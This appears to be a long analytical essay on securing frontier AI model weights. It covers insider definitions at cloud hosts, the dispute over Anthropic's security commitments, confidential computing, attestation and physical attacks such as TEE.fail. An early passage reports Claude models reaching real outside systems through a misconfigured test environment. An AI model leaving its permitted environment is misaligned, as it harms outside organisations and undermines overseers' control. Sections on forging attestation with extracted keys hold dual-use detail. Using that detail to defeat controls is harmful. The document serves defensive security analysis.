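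Few weight leaks have become public since then. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues still used LLaMA as their example of exposed weights, and most of their other examples concern different kinds of failure. In one, a contractor working on Anthropic's models left a folder of guidance about websites open to anyone, with no evidence of malicious use. They also say that incident disclosure remains limited, so the small number of known leaks may partly reflect a lack of reporting.

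Contractors can also fail in ways unrelated to theft. Claude models reached real computer systems through a third party's misconfigured test environment. Nobody reported stolen weights, and a flow-down clause about protecting the weights would not have helped the organisations whose systems the models entered. Anthropic had supplied the models and the third party had supplied the environment, so each had some reason to expect the other to check the internet connection. An agreement for that kind of test needs to specify who checks the connection, who can stop the test, and who warns outside organisations if the model gets out of the test environment.

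## Whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders

A cloud provider may agree to all of a developer's contract terms and still employ someone who wants to steal the weights. Security practitioners distinguish between outsiders, who have to break in, and insiders, who can do harm with access they were given. Practitioners use firewalls and software updates to keep outsiders out, and background checks, second approvals and access logs to restrain insiders.

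A technician who repairs servers in a rented data centre works for the cloud provider but may spend every shift beside the servers that hold a developer's weights. In November 2025, people argued publicly about whether such a technician is an insider. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs the online forum LessWrong, claimed in a post there, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. Much of the discussion under the post was about what Anthropic meant by "insider".

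### Three definitions

"Insider" could mean someone who works for the developer, someone with authorised access to the weights, or someone with access to a machine that holds them. The table shows how these definitions apply to an engineer at the developer who can request access to the weights, a technician at the cloud provider who replaces faulty parts, and an executive at the cloud provider who never visits the data centre but can give orders to those who do.

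| An insider is someone who... | Developer's engineer | Data-centre technician | Cloud executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| works for the developer | Insider | Outsider | Outsider |
| has authorised access to the weights | Insider | Outsider, unless the job includes reading them | Outsider, unless the developer has agreed to such access |
| has access to a machine that holds the weights | Insider | Insider | Insider, if being able to send someone in counts as access |

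The employment definition is the easiest to apply, and it matches the developer's direct control over each person. The developer can vet, monitor and dismiss its own engineer, but it has to ask the cloud provider to do the same with the technician.

Authorised access means having permission, which can be very different from having the ability to take the weights. An engineer may have permission to use the weights on a network that blocks every attempt to copy them out. A technician without permission may be able to read them from a machine's memory.

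Access to the machine is the closest of the three to opportunity, but its limits are unclear. It could include electricians, cleaners and anyone else who can unlock the door. Executives are the hardest case because their power lies in giving orders. An executive who wanted the weights could send in a team and tell the people who keep the entry logs to ignore the visit.

The technician is also an insider at the cloud provider under any of these definitions, so the provider should already have defences against its own staff. A developer can insist on them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic required partners hosting its models to have security controls equivalent to its own, including "insider threat protections", audit logging and approval of access. These controls could work well against a technician acting alone, but would be much less effective against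 an executive who can overrule the people running them.

### How CISA and RAND use the word

The US agency CISA defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. These resources include buildings, equipment and networks as well as information, and CISA's examples of insiders include vendors and repair staff.

A cloud provider's technician seems to count as an insider of the developer, but this depends on whether the rented servers are the developer's resources. If they are, the technician has authorised access to them and is the developer's insider. If the developer's only resource is the file of weights, the technician has no authorised access to the developer's resources and is an insider only at the cloud provider.

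The RAND report is less clear. Its third security level is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups. The report gives "company employees" as an example of insiders, which implies that there are other kinds. But a commenter on Habryka's post found that it mentions only employees nearly everywhere else it discusses insider threats. A developer that promised to meet the third level could therefore reasonably disagree with its critics about whether it had promised to stop a cloud provider's technician.

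### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is a voluntary public commitment about catastrophic risks. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and was in force during the dispute. For its more capable models, Anthropic promised to meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, which should leave the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4.

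The attackers in scope were hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams", "internal employees", and state programmes using broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target it, as well as about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new attacks using zero-days (flaws that defenders don't yet know about).

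A footnote to "internal employees" describes two kinds of insider. A basic insider does not have "persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider has persistent access to those systems or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but put sophisticated ones out of scope.

Before version 2.2, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It explained the wider exclusion in the policy's changelog. One danger it considered was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, which it thought more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards) than from theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

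Anthropic also committed to documenting how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". So a copy at a cloud provider had to meet the same standard as a copy on Anthropic's own machines. But the clause doesn't require Anthropic to publish the documentation, and it leaves open whether the partner's staff are among the attackers the standard covers.

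A broad definition of "insider" narrowed the commitment in Anthropic's policy, whereas it usually leads security teams to watch more people. The policy's commitment did not cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic had therefore promised to stop a cloud provider's technician from stealing the weights if the technician counted as an outsider working for a corporate espionage team, but not if the technician counted as an insider with persistent access to the machines.

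### Whether the promise covered spies at the cloud companies

Habryka argued that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams and was probably in breach of that promise. He reasoned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could field such teams, that these companies held Claude's weights in ordinary data centres, and that physical access would be enough to extract the weights. He didn't think hosting the weights this way was especially reckless, but mainly wanted the policy to mean what it appeared to mean.

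His first premise fails if the cloud companies fall under one of the policy's exceptions. He thought the exception for about ten very capable groups didn't cover them, because the companies' spies would need neither state backing nor new zero-day attacks. He also thought that if it covered Amazon and Google, it would have to cover many other organisations of similar ability, well over ten in total.

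The exception for sophisticated insiders was more disputed. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied that the May 2025 change had put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He cited CISA's definition of an insider and argued that people with authorised access form a natural category, because they are all difficult to defend against and a company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vet its members. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, also pointed to the May change in an email that Habryka summarised.

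Habryka said that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He thought the broad reading led to absurd results, because Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a rival company's chief executive, call that person an insider, and still comply with its policy. He guessed that the broad reading would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Nobody at Anthropic confirmed either estimate.

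Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and thought that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders in the category. The two men turned out to be counting different groups. Habryka was counting people with access to the machines, as the footnote's wording suggests, while Karnofsky meant people with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky said he didn't know why Anthropic had written "systems that process model weights".

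He later clarified that he considered partner employees in scope if they had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. Under that reading, Anthropic's promise again covers the technician, along with any cloud executive who has no authorised access. He thereby conceded most of Habryka's first premise. He added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident.

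The text of version 2.2 mostly supports Habryka's reading of "insider". The footnote is attached to "internal employees", and the changelog also refers to employees. In the footnote, "insider" can't mean someone with access to the weights, since a basic insider has none. It could have CISA's meaning, because an employee who never touches the weights still has a badge and a laptop. But if CISA's definition made technicians insiders, their persistent access to the machines would make them sophisticated insiders, and Karnofsky's clarification would contradict the footnote. Karnofsky's position is a sensible security policy, but it differs slightly from the policy Anthropic wrote.

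Habryka's other evidence is weaker. He had consulted between five and 15 people, and some chatbots, which also agreed with him. He was 75 per cent confident that a neutral third party would side with him. No such party had a formal role, because under version 2.2 Anthropic's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decides how to resolve unintended ambiguities. Anthropic also promised to try to clarify them in the next update.

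### Whether the cloud companies would try

Karnofsky doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. Habryka guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three had a corporate espionage team capable of it, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He expected such a theft to cause a scandal about as large as the one over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. That scandal was very damaging, but the cheating shows that large companies sometimes take such risks.

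Neither of them had direct evidence. The incentives support Karnofsky's view, since a cloud company caught stealing one customer's property could lose many other customers. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, so stealing from it would damage a company they partly own. But Google and Microsoft develop AI models themselves and could learn a lot from a competitor's models.

A low probability of attack doesn't show that Anthropic was keeping its promise, though. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams in general, without exempting those that were unlikely to attack. A low probability is a good reason to change the promise or to spend the security budget elsewhere.

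A thief might also not need an executive's help. Suppose a criminal group pays a data-centre technician to copy the weights. The group is in scope. The technician is in scope under Karnofsky's clarification, but not if the footnote covers partners' staff. A policy that lists attackers one by one handles this case badly, because recruiting someone who already works beside a well-defended machine may be an outsider's most practical way to reach it.

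### Whether the weights were in ordinary data centres

Habryka inferred the weights' locations from where customers could use Claude. Amazon and Google offered it in many regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would too. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras at these sites, or entry logs that the cloud companies couldn't alter.

Parts of this inference are weak. Cloud companies route requests between regions, so a listed region may hold no weights, and in April 2026 Anthropic was still running the models behind Microsoft's service itself. Habryka had also suggested, with little confidence, that many less capable attackers might get in through Microsoft, which has a poorer reputation for security. That worry was probably premature. But Amazon's service ran in Amazon's own accounts, so his premise holds for at least one large host.

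Clinton's first reply addressed this part of the argument. He wrote that Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, that cloud environments were "no different", and that it had made no exceptions. He couldn't discuss particular partners.

If the protections were equivalent, the data centres weren't ordinary in the sense Habryka meant. But the same control can protect the weights in one place and not in another. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. This stops an engineer who requests them through Anthropic's systems, whether they are stored in its own office or at Amazon, but not a technician who opens the server without requesting access.

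Habryka asked Clinton whether he was confident that none of the cloud companies could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's help. Habryka agreed that a yes would put Anthropic in compliance. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly in public that the May change had excluded sophisticated insiders. Clinton's first defence, equal protection at every site, would mean that Anthropic was keeping its promise, whereas this one would mean that the promise never covered these attackers. Clinton also made some comments off the record, which may have dealt with the question more directly.

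### Whether physical access would be enough

Habryka thought a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights from a running machine without much difficulty. He cited an Anthropic paper on what data centres would need to do for confidential inference, meaning confidential computing applied to a running model. Most of those measures were not standard practice, and he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's own hosts hadn't yet adopted them.

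Karnofsky guessed that people who could log in to the same machines but had no authorised access to the weights would find it quite difficult to take them, though he wasn't confident. Another commenter objected that being physically near a server doesn't give someone access to its data, and argued that Amazon designs its systems so that its own staff can't get that access. Habryka replied that attackers have a long record of defeating the security of hardware when they have unrestricted physical access to it.

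Once Karnofsky had accepted that technicians without authorised access were in scope, Anthropic's compliance depended on whether those technicians could get the weights out. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, although he said he didn't know all the details of how it had checked its partners' controls. Habryka still thought it unlikely that Anthropic was so well protected. Neither could point to a public test of the machines that held Claude's weights, so an outsider had no good way to tell who was right.

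### What changed in 2026

Habryka suggested three remedies, in order of preference: explicitly exempting major cloud providers, using a different word for the people Anthropic meant to exclude, or at least defining "insider". Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy.

That version, 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adopted none of the three. It removed the list of attackers and the clause on third-party environments, and did not define "insider". Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but moved their description to separate Risk Reports. The dispute over the old wording largely lapsed because most of that wording was gone.

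Version 3.0 gives some hints about who might be an insider. Its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't commit to following alone, cover AI that could automate the work of large research teams. Developers of such AI should guard against "malicious employees and other insiders", which implies that some insiders are not employees. Anthropic also plans to monitor its own development work for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. AI systems have access without being employees, so Anthropic can't be defining insiders by employment there.

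Another of these recommendations could affect cloud companies more directly. Anthropic suggests that developers bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google joined such a regime, Anthropic would not need to defend its weights against Google, which is both a competitor and a host. This is reasonable if the regime deters its members from theft, but it assumes more trust between rivals than any existing regime provides.

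Anthropic (2026) had revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Its summaries of these versions cover topics such as outside review of the Risk Reports and the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. They list no change concerning hosts or insiders.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February as the first of the new reports, kept the old exclusion. It lists corporate espionage actors among those the company defends against, but puts "insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights" out of scope. Karnofsky had been unable to explain nearly the same wording three months earlier. The security appendices don't specify whether a host's staff are insiders, so a reader could still count the technician as an insider or not.

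The ten weight-protection controls in that report show more clearly whom Anthropic can stop. Several apply to its own people and equipment. A second employee approves access, only approved software runs on employees' devices, and systems containing the weights accept logins only from devices that Anthropic manages. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Other controls, such as central monitoring and limits on outgoing bandwidth, could catch a technician who tried to send the weights out over a network Anthropic controls.

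None of the ten is described as restricting who can enter a host's building or open its servers. Anthropic lists physical attacks and the compromise of cloud infrastructure among the threats it considers. But in its 2025 report on ASL-3, its examples of physical attacks were intruders in its offices and people coercing its employees, and it mentioned attacks on cloud providers under supply chains. That category makes sense for an attack on the provider but fits poorly when the attacker is one of the provider's own executives.

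Anthropic's August 2026 report listed the same ten kinds of control and again put sophisticated insiders out of scope. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. The redactions may well be justified, since the details could help a thief, but they also prevent the public from knowing whether any of the exceptions concern cloud providers. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it closes off easier ways of misusing its models, so a weakness at a cloud provider is likely to matter more over time.

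### When the developer runs its own data centres

Anthropic has since begun to take on more of the physical security work itself. In October, Anthropic (2026) added data-centre physical security and platform security to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of public goals that it says are not hard commitments. It said these matter more as it builds its own data centres and runs more models on "bare metal", meaning machines without a cloud provider's hypervisor.

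These goals are part of a wider programme in which Anthropic hopes to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. In the same update, Anthropic reported on a prototype of how its work would run under extreme security, including systems cut off from outside networks. The company concentrated on how much these measures would reduce productivity and did not focus on physical security of the same standard. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

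If Anthropic owned the building and employed the technicians, they would be insiders by any ordinary definition, and Anthropic could vet them and control their access directly. Those with persistent access to the machines would clearly be sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic's current protections are not meant to stop. Anthropic could therefore gain a great deal of practical control over its technicians while formally promising less protection against them than Karnofsky described for a partner's staff.

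On bare-metal machines in a provider's data center, Anthropic would control more of the software, which removes some ways for the provider's administrators to reach the weights. The provider's staff would still be able to physically open the servers.

Google trains its own models and also sells access to Claude, so a technician in one of its data centres might repair a server running Gemini and another running Claude on the same day. Under the employment definition, that technician is an insider for Gemini and an outsider for Claude, although the opportunity to steal is much the same. Google can dismiss a technician it no longer trusts, whereas Anthropic would have to learn of the problem and then ask Google to act.

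## Hardware and encryption that limit what a holder can do

Whether a data-centre technician counts as an insider matters less if the technician can't read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent such access using hardware. The developer sends an encrypted copy of the weights to someone else's machine, and the key goes only to a machine that has produced evidence of the hardware and software it is running.

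A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor and memory that the hardware separates from everything else on the machine. Even the operating system can't read a TEE's memory. The hardware also disables tools for pausing or tracing the program inside, and it can sign a report identifying that program. These protections have to be in hardware because an administrator could get around a software barrier by loading other software.

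*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic, sets out a design for running trained models in this way. The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the operating system, network and storage, and that the developer, host and user all distrust one another.

Such a system can protect the user's prompts, the model's weights, or both, so a promise to protect one doesn't cover the other. Anthropic cites protecting model weights as one of its two main reasons for adopting these tools. It described the work as research, and the design is a set of principles and doesn't describe the machines that run Claude.

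### One deployment, step by step

Suppose a developer licenses a model to a partner that will run it on its own servers. The steps below combine the 2025 design with NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of the chip maker's guide to such deployments.

The developer first encrypts the weights and the architecture on its own systems. It typically encrypts the file with one key, then encrypts that key with a second one kept in a key management service. The service decrypts data on request without giving out the second key. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage. The developer also builds and signs the software that will run the model, and writes a policy listing the hardware and software that may receive the key to the file.

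The partner switches on the protected mode of its processors and accelerators and starts the developer's software. As the machine starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software, called measurements. A verifier sends the machine a single-use random number. The machine returns an attestation containing the measurements, bound to that number and signed with a key that depends on the hardware. Because the number is different each time, the partner cannot reuse an attestation it recorded before changing the software.

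The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, then compares the measurements with the policy. NVIDIA's verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and accelerators in an unapproved state. A second component, the key broker, confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result.

If everything matches, the broker releases the weight key. It first encrypts that key with a temporary public key, which the protected program generated and the attestation includes. The encrypted key passes through the partner's network, but only the protected program can decrypt it.

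That program then decrypts the weights inside protected memory, loads them into the accelerators and answers requests. It needs full access to the weights to do this, so they stay secure only if the program never sends them anywhere else.

As the owner of the weights, the developer would have to answer to the public for a leak at any of these steps. The table shows who would have to explain the failure first.

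| Step | Who must be trusted | Who would have to explain a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the weights and writing the policy | The developer's staff, who still handle the unencrypted file | Developer |
| Producing the attestation | The chip makers whose hardware measures and signs | Chip maker |
| Checking the attestation | The verifier's operator and whoever keeps the list of approved software | Verifier's operator, or the developer if its list was wrong |
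| Releasing the key | Anyone who can use the key service or change its policy | Key service's operator |
| Decrypting and running the model | The chip makers and the authors of the protected program | Chip maker for a flaw in the hardware, developer for a flaw in its program, partner for updates it failed to install |

The partner is absent from the middle column by design. The partner can still switch the machines off, so the developer relies on it to keep them running.

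### What an attestation proves

A valid attestation shows that genuine hardware reported certain software. If that approved software contains a bug, the attestation will still be valid, and an attacker who exploits the bug may be able to run code next to the decrypted weights. NVIDIA therefore claims too much when it writes that the broker releases the key once the hardware "mathematically proves the enclave is secure" (an enclave is a TEE).

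Somebody therefore has to check the software before the developer approves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party audit the source code, but add that this isn't enough because the compiled program may not match the source. If the partner compiles it, the developer can't be sure that the partner hasn't added a way to export the weights. If the developer compiles it, as in NVIDIA's guide, the partner has the same worry about its customers' prompts. They prefer a reproducible build, in which the parties compile the same source separately and compare the results.

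The list of approved software also needs maintenance. If a developer finds a flaw in an old version but forgets to remove that version from the list, an attacker can run it, obtain a valid attestation, receive the key and exploit the flaw. The hardware has not failed, so responsibility lies with the person who should have updated the list. An agreement that treats the protected machine as the only safeguard might not name that person.

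### Where to keep the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service, and each choice gives somebody different power over the weights.

The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the cloud provider's own key service, under the developer's account. Cloud providers already support policies that release keys only to protected machines. But the provider runs the service, so it could in principle bypass the policy and decrypt the weights, which the encryption is meant to prevent. An intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could also decrypt the weights by finding the encrypted file and granting themselves permission.

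The developer can instead run a key service on its own machine. This removes the provider's control over the policy, but the developer has to build the service securely, connect it over an outside network and check attestations correctly. A mistake in checking signatures could let an attacker pass off malicious software as the approved program.

The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the RAND report effectively requires this for SL4 and SL5. This setup is awkward because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a machine that holds the only copy of the key in memory has to stay on.

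Under NVIDIA's guide, the developer uploads its keys to an "on-prem" key management system, which could mean on the developer's premises or the partner's. NVIDIA also says that the model provider controls the keys, which would be hard to guarantee if the partner hosted and administered the system. A developer following the guide should specify in the contract whose premises will be used.

A key service under the developer's control also gives the developer its own log. On a service such as Amazon Bedrock, the developer can't see who opens the weight file. If the model needed a key from the developer each time it started, the developer would at least know when and where each copy became readable. For very risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest also keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. Neither measure would record someone reading the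 decrypted weights from memory.

### What confidential accelerators cover

Accelerators are separate from the main processor, so protecting only the processor's memory leaves the weights exposed on the way to the accelerator and inside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two solutions.

Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own TEE. They can receive encrypted weights and decrypt them internally, or exchange data with a TEE on the main processor through an encrypted channel. For accelerators without a TEE, the system can give the processor's TEE exclusive use of the connection to the accelerator, but data then crosses that connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is "not airtight".

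NVIDIA's newer Blackwell accelerators also support confidential computing. Frontier developers now protect their models by serving them through cloud APIs, and NVIDIA presents confidential computing as a way to place those models on machines that customers control. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* reports that Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, already use Blackwell accelerators to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, and that the speech company Deepgram does something similar with the security company Fortanix.

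The 2025 design treats the accelerator as a single device and excludes the connections between accelerators, but a frontier model runs on many accelerators that constantly exchange data. A developer should ask a host for evidence about every accelerator and the links between them, since a valid report from one device provides little information about the others.

The design also covers only inference, the running of a finished model. Researchers who train, adapt or study a model usually need the weights outside any TEE, which leaves unprotected copies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an insecure backup can undo the protection of the running model. For the most dangerous models, they mention training inside a TEE so that even the developer's own staff never see the weights, but they don't design such a system.

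These protections seem to slow systems only modestly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims 98 per cent of the performance of unprotected systems. At that rate, an operator would need about 200 extra accelerators for every 10,000 to do the same work. The figure comes from the seller, and the slowdown probably depends on how much encrypted data a model moves between devices. Engineers also lose some debugging and performance tools, because those tools could reveal the weights.

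### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Two companies that want to use this hardware still need to agree on which software may unlock which model. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open format for recording such agreements. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the release as a developer preview with a software kit and a public test suite. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explained the format later that month in Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

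A manifest identifies a particular set of weights and carries a policy listing the approved measurements of the serving software and the evidence the hardware must supply. The "builder", usually the developer, and a "custodian" both sign the manifest. The key broker stores the identity of the manifest it is configured to trust, because otherwise someone could submit their own policy with valid signatures.

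The second signature resembles the acceptance that makes a holder a custodian in OCTAVE Allegro. The storage company in the earlier example could not have signed one, because it didn't know what was on its drives. But WCM uses "custodian" for the party that operates the key-release service, which may or may not also operate the servers. If a partner fills both roles, it controls the key as well as the machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against this, saying that anyone other than the model's owner who controls the key service can technically decrypt the weights if only software policies restrain them.

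WCM also requires the serving software to renew its permission at agreed intervals. If the permission lapses, the software must stop and erase its key. A developer could therefore withdraw a model from a partner much as it cancels an API key, provided nobody has already copied the decrypted weights.

With a 24-hour renewal interval, a partner that the developer no longer trusts may be able to run the model for another day, but with a ten-minute interval, a short fault in the key service could stop every copy. A government site with no outside connection can't renew through the developer's service. It would need a key service on its own network, where the agency's administrators could probably reach the keys.

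Siddique states several limits himself:

- The specification has not reached version 1.0, and other organisations still need to build their own versions of it.
- An approved measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the developer approves a program that can export weights, it can still export them after attestation.
- A program can record that it has erased a key without having erased it from the machine's memory, so operators have to confirm this separately.
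- The public example uses artificial evidence and a placeholder key. It loads no model and runs no protected hardware.
- The software passed all 91 cases in the test suite, but he calls this a self-test, not independent certification. The suite doesn't check the cryptographic evidence from accelerators.

OPAQUE says it has also run the key exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers on Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Help Net Security advises builders to test the machine they plan to use.

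Announcing the format, Siddique said that existing confidential AI protects the customer from the model, whereas "WCM protects the model from the customer". Pattern Labs and Anthropic had already described protecting weights from customers in 2025. WCM adds a common document that both parties sign and a broker can check automatically. This would be useful even to a developer that wrote its own software, because the agreement and the technical policy often end up in different departments.

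### Physical attacks and the hardware's signing keys

Confidential computing protects better against someone who reaches the machine through software than against someone who can open it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the risks inherent in the hardware, which a developer can't remove by using the hardware carefully.

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published a physical attack called TEE.fail. They placed an inexpensive device between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secrets from protected environments made by Intel and AMD, including keys used to sign attestations. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

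The reply is consistent with the industry's own goal. The Confidential Computing Consortium, as quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, aims to make reading a TEE's contents no longer an "economically or logically viable attack". That may be enough to protect a company's payroll data, but an attack that takes a few thousand dollars and some weeks of skilled work costs very little compared with training a frontier model, and a thief who needs only one success can afford many attempts.

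RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attacks. Hardware whose makers exclude those attacks from their threat models presumably can't meet the conditions alone, so the building also needs guards, cameras and locked cabinets. This arrangement is weak on a customer's premises because the infrastructure's owner controls the locks and cameras, and NVIDIA calls theft by that owner the biggest risk for model providers.

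An attacker who extracts a signing key from one machine can sign a false report claiming that another, ordinary computer is a protected one, then use that report to request the key to the weights. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature can't show whether the signing key is still in the authorised hardware. OPAQUE refers readers to research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

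If a policy accepts any genuine chip of a certain type, an attacker could extract a key without entering the partner's building, by buying a server with the same type of chip and taking it apart. They would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to reach the key service, which is a good reason to guard both. The developer can also accept only chips on a list of known machines. Chip makers can revoke compromised keys, and the broker should check for revoked keys, but revocation helps only after someone has noticed the compromise.

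Everyone who relies on attestation also relies on the organisation at the top of the certificate chain. If someone stole that organisation's keys, or a government forced it to sign a false certificate, every broker that trusted it could be deceived. Unlike the risks that each holder adds separately, this one can affect all holders at once.

The five holders in the earlier example had yearly chances of a leak between 1 and 5 per cent, and a combined chance of about 11.5 per cent. If protected hardware cut each holder's chance by four-fifths, the combined chance would fall to about 2.4 per cent. A 1 per cent yearly chance that a thief could forge attestations for all five would raise the total to about 3.4 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how the hardware can be well worth using and still leave the chip maker as large a source of risk as the weakest holder, whose chance has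 fallen to 1 per cent.

### Secure weight modules and purpose-built data centres

One response to physical attacks is to build hardware specifically for weights. *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker and colleagues, lists a "tamper-proof secure weight module" among ten priorities for the field. This would be specialised hardware that resists attempts to steal or misuse the weights inside it. Despite the module's name, the paper describes it as "tamper-resistant", which is a weaker claim.

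Banks use small devices called hardware security modules to hold encryption keys. Such a device performs calculations with a key without revealing it, and many models erase the key if someone opens the case. Protecting a frontier model's weights this way would be much harder. If the module only stored the weights and passed them to ordinary accelerators, a thief could attack the accelerators. To prevent this, the module would also have to contain the accelerators, with their power supply and cooling. A technician couldn't replace a faulty part without opening the case, so operators would need spare modules and probably a way to return broken ones to the manufacturer.

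More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the priorities by importance and by cost-effectiveness. For importance, they put developing a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states first, confidential computing fourth and the secure weight module eighth. None of their top six priorities for cost-effectiveness involves protected hardware. This seems reasonable, because no one has designed the module yet, while a library of security resources, which they ranked first for cost-effectiveness, could be ready in months.

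Gekker and colleagues disclose commercial interests in some of their recommendations. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments. Two of the three founded the company and own shares in it. They acknowledge that it could gain from recommendations on red-teaming, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents, the subject of another group of recommendations. RAND gave independent reviewers the disclosures before they assessed the work.

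The recommendations they single out don't include confidential computing or the weight module. However, staff at Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which designed confidential inference systems with Anthropic, helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. That work gives the company relevant expertise and some reason to favour confidential computing. The experts did the ranking themselves, which limits how much the company's interest could have affected the results.

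RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies a similar idea to a whole site. The facility would have only the features it needs to run a model, with fixed software, limited outside connections and restricted physical access. Its designers would use formal methods to prove mathematically how the most important components behave. RAND believes organisations could build such centres now with proven technologies, but recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A commercial partner that updates its software every week would find one very hard to use.

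### Models that a holder can't use without permission

All of these systems decrypt the weights somewhere. Homomorphic encryption would avoid that by computing on encrypted numbers, so the holder's machine would never contain readable weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it isn't yet mature enough to run AI models at the necessary scale and speed.

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming "Open AI"*, propose a different kind of restriction. The owner would alter a model so that it gives good answers only with the owner's permission, then let anyone download it. For each request *x*, the user's software would compute a fingerprint *h(x)* and send it to the owner. The owner would combine the fingerprint with a secret key *k* to make a token:

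*p = σ(h(x), k)*

The altered model should give nearly the same output as the original when it receives the right token, and useless output when the token is false or was made for another request. The owner could charge for each token or refuse to issue one.

Cheng and colleagues require that an attacker be unable to build a version that works without tokens, even if the attacker can inspect every number in the altered model and has obtained many valid tokens with their outputs. They argue that such models are feasible but call for more research into how to make them. If the restriction failed once, anyone could share the unlocked model permanently, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the restriction for weights it considers dangerous.

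A reliable version would change who needs to guard the file. A storage company could lose the altered model without giving the thief much, but a leak of the owner's secret key would be disastrous. The developer could also be blamed for each use it approved, although a fingerprint might not reveal what the user had asked.

### New entries on the container map

With confidential computing, the partner is still responsible for its building, power supply and firmware updates, but the chip maker and whoever runs the key service now share its duty to keep the weights secret while the model runs. Both belong on the developer's container map, or on the separate map it keeps for its keys.

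A developer using protected hardware has decided not to trust the people who run the machine, and relies on the chip maker's design to keep them out. That design can fail even when the partner has done everything it promised. A hospital's billing database also depends on the server's chips, but the hospital already trusts the people who run the server, so it wouldn't list Intel as a custodian when assessing the database.

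The chip maker fits the role of custodian poorly. It usually sells to the partner or to a server manufacturer and may have no contract with the developer. It sets its own security requirements and decides which attacks its protections won't cover. NVIDIA describes attestation as the point where "the business agreement becomes enforceable", but that agreement is between the developer and its partner. In OCTAVE Allegro's terms, the chip maker controls part of the asset's protection without having accepted the owner's requirements, much like the storage company with the unlabelled drives.

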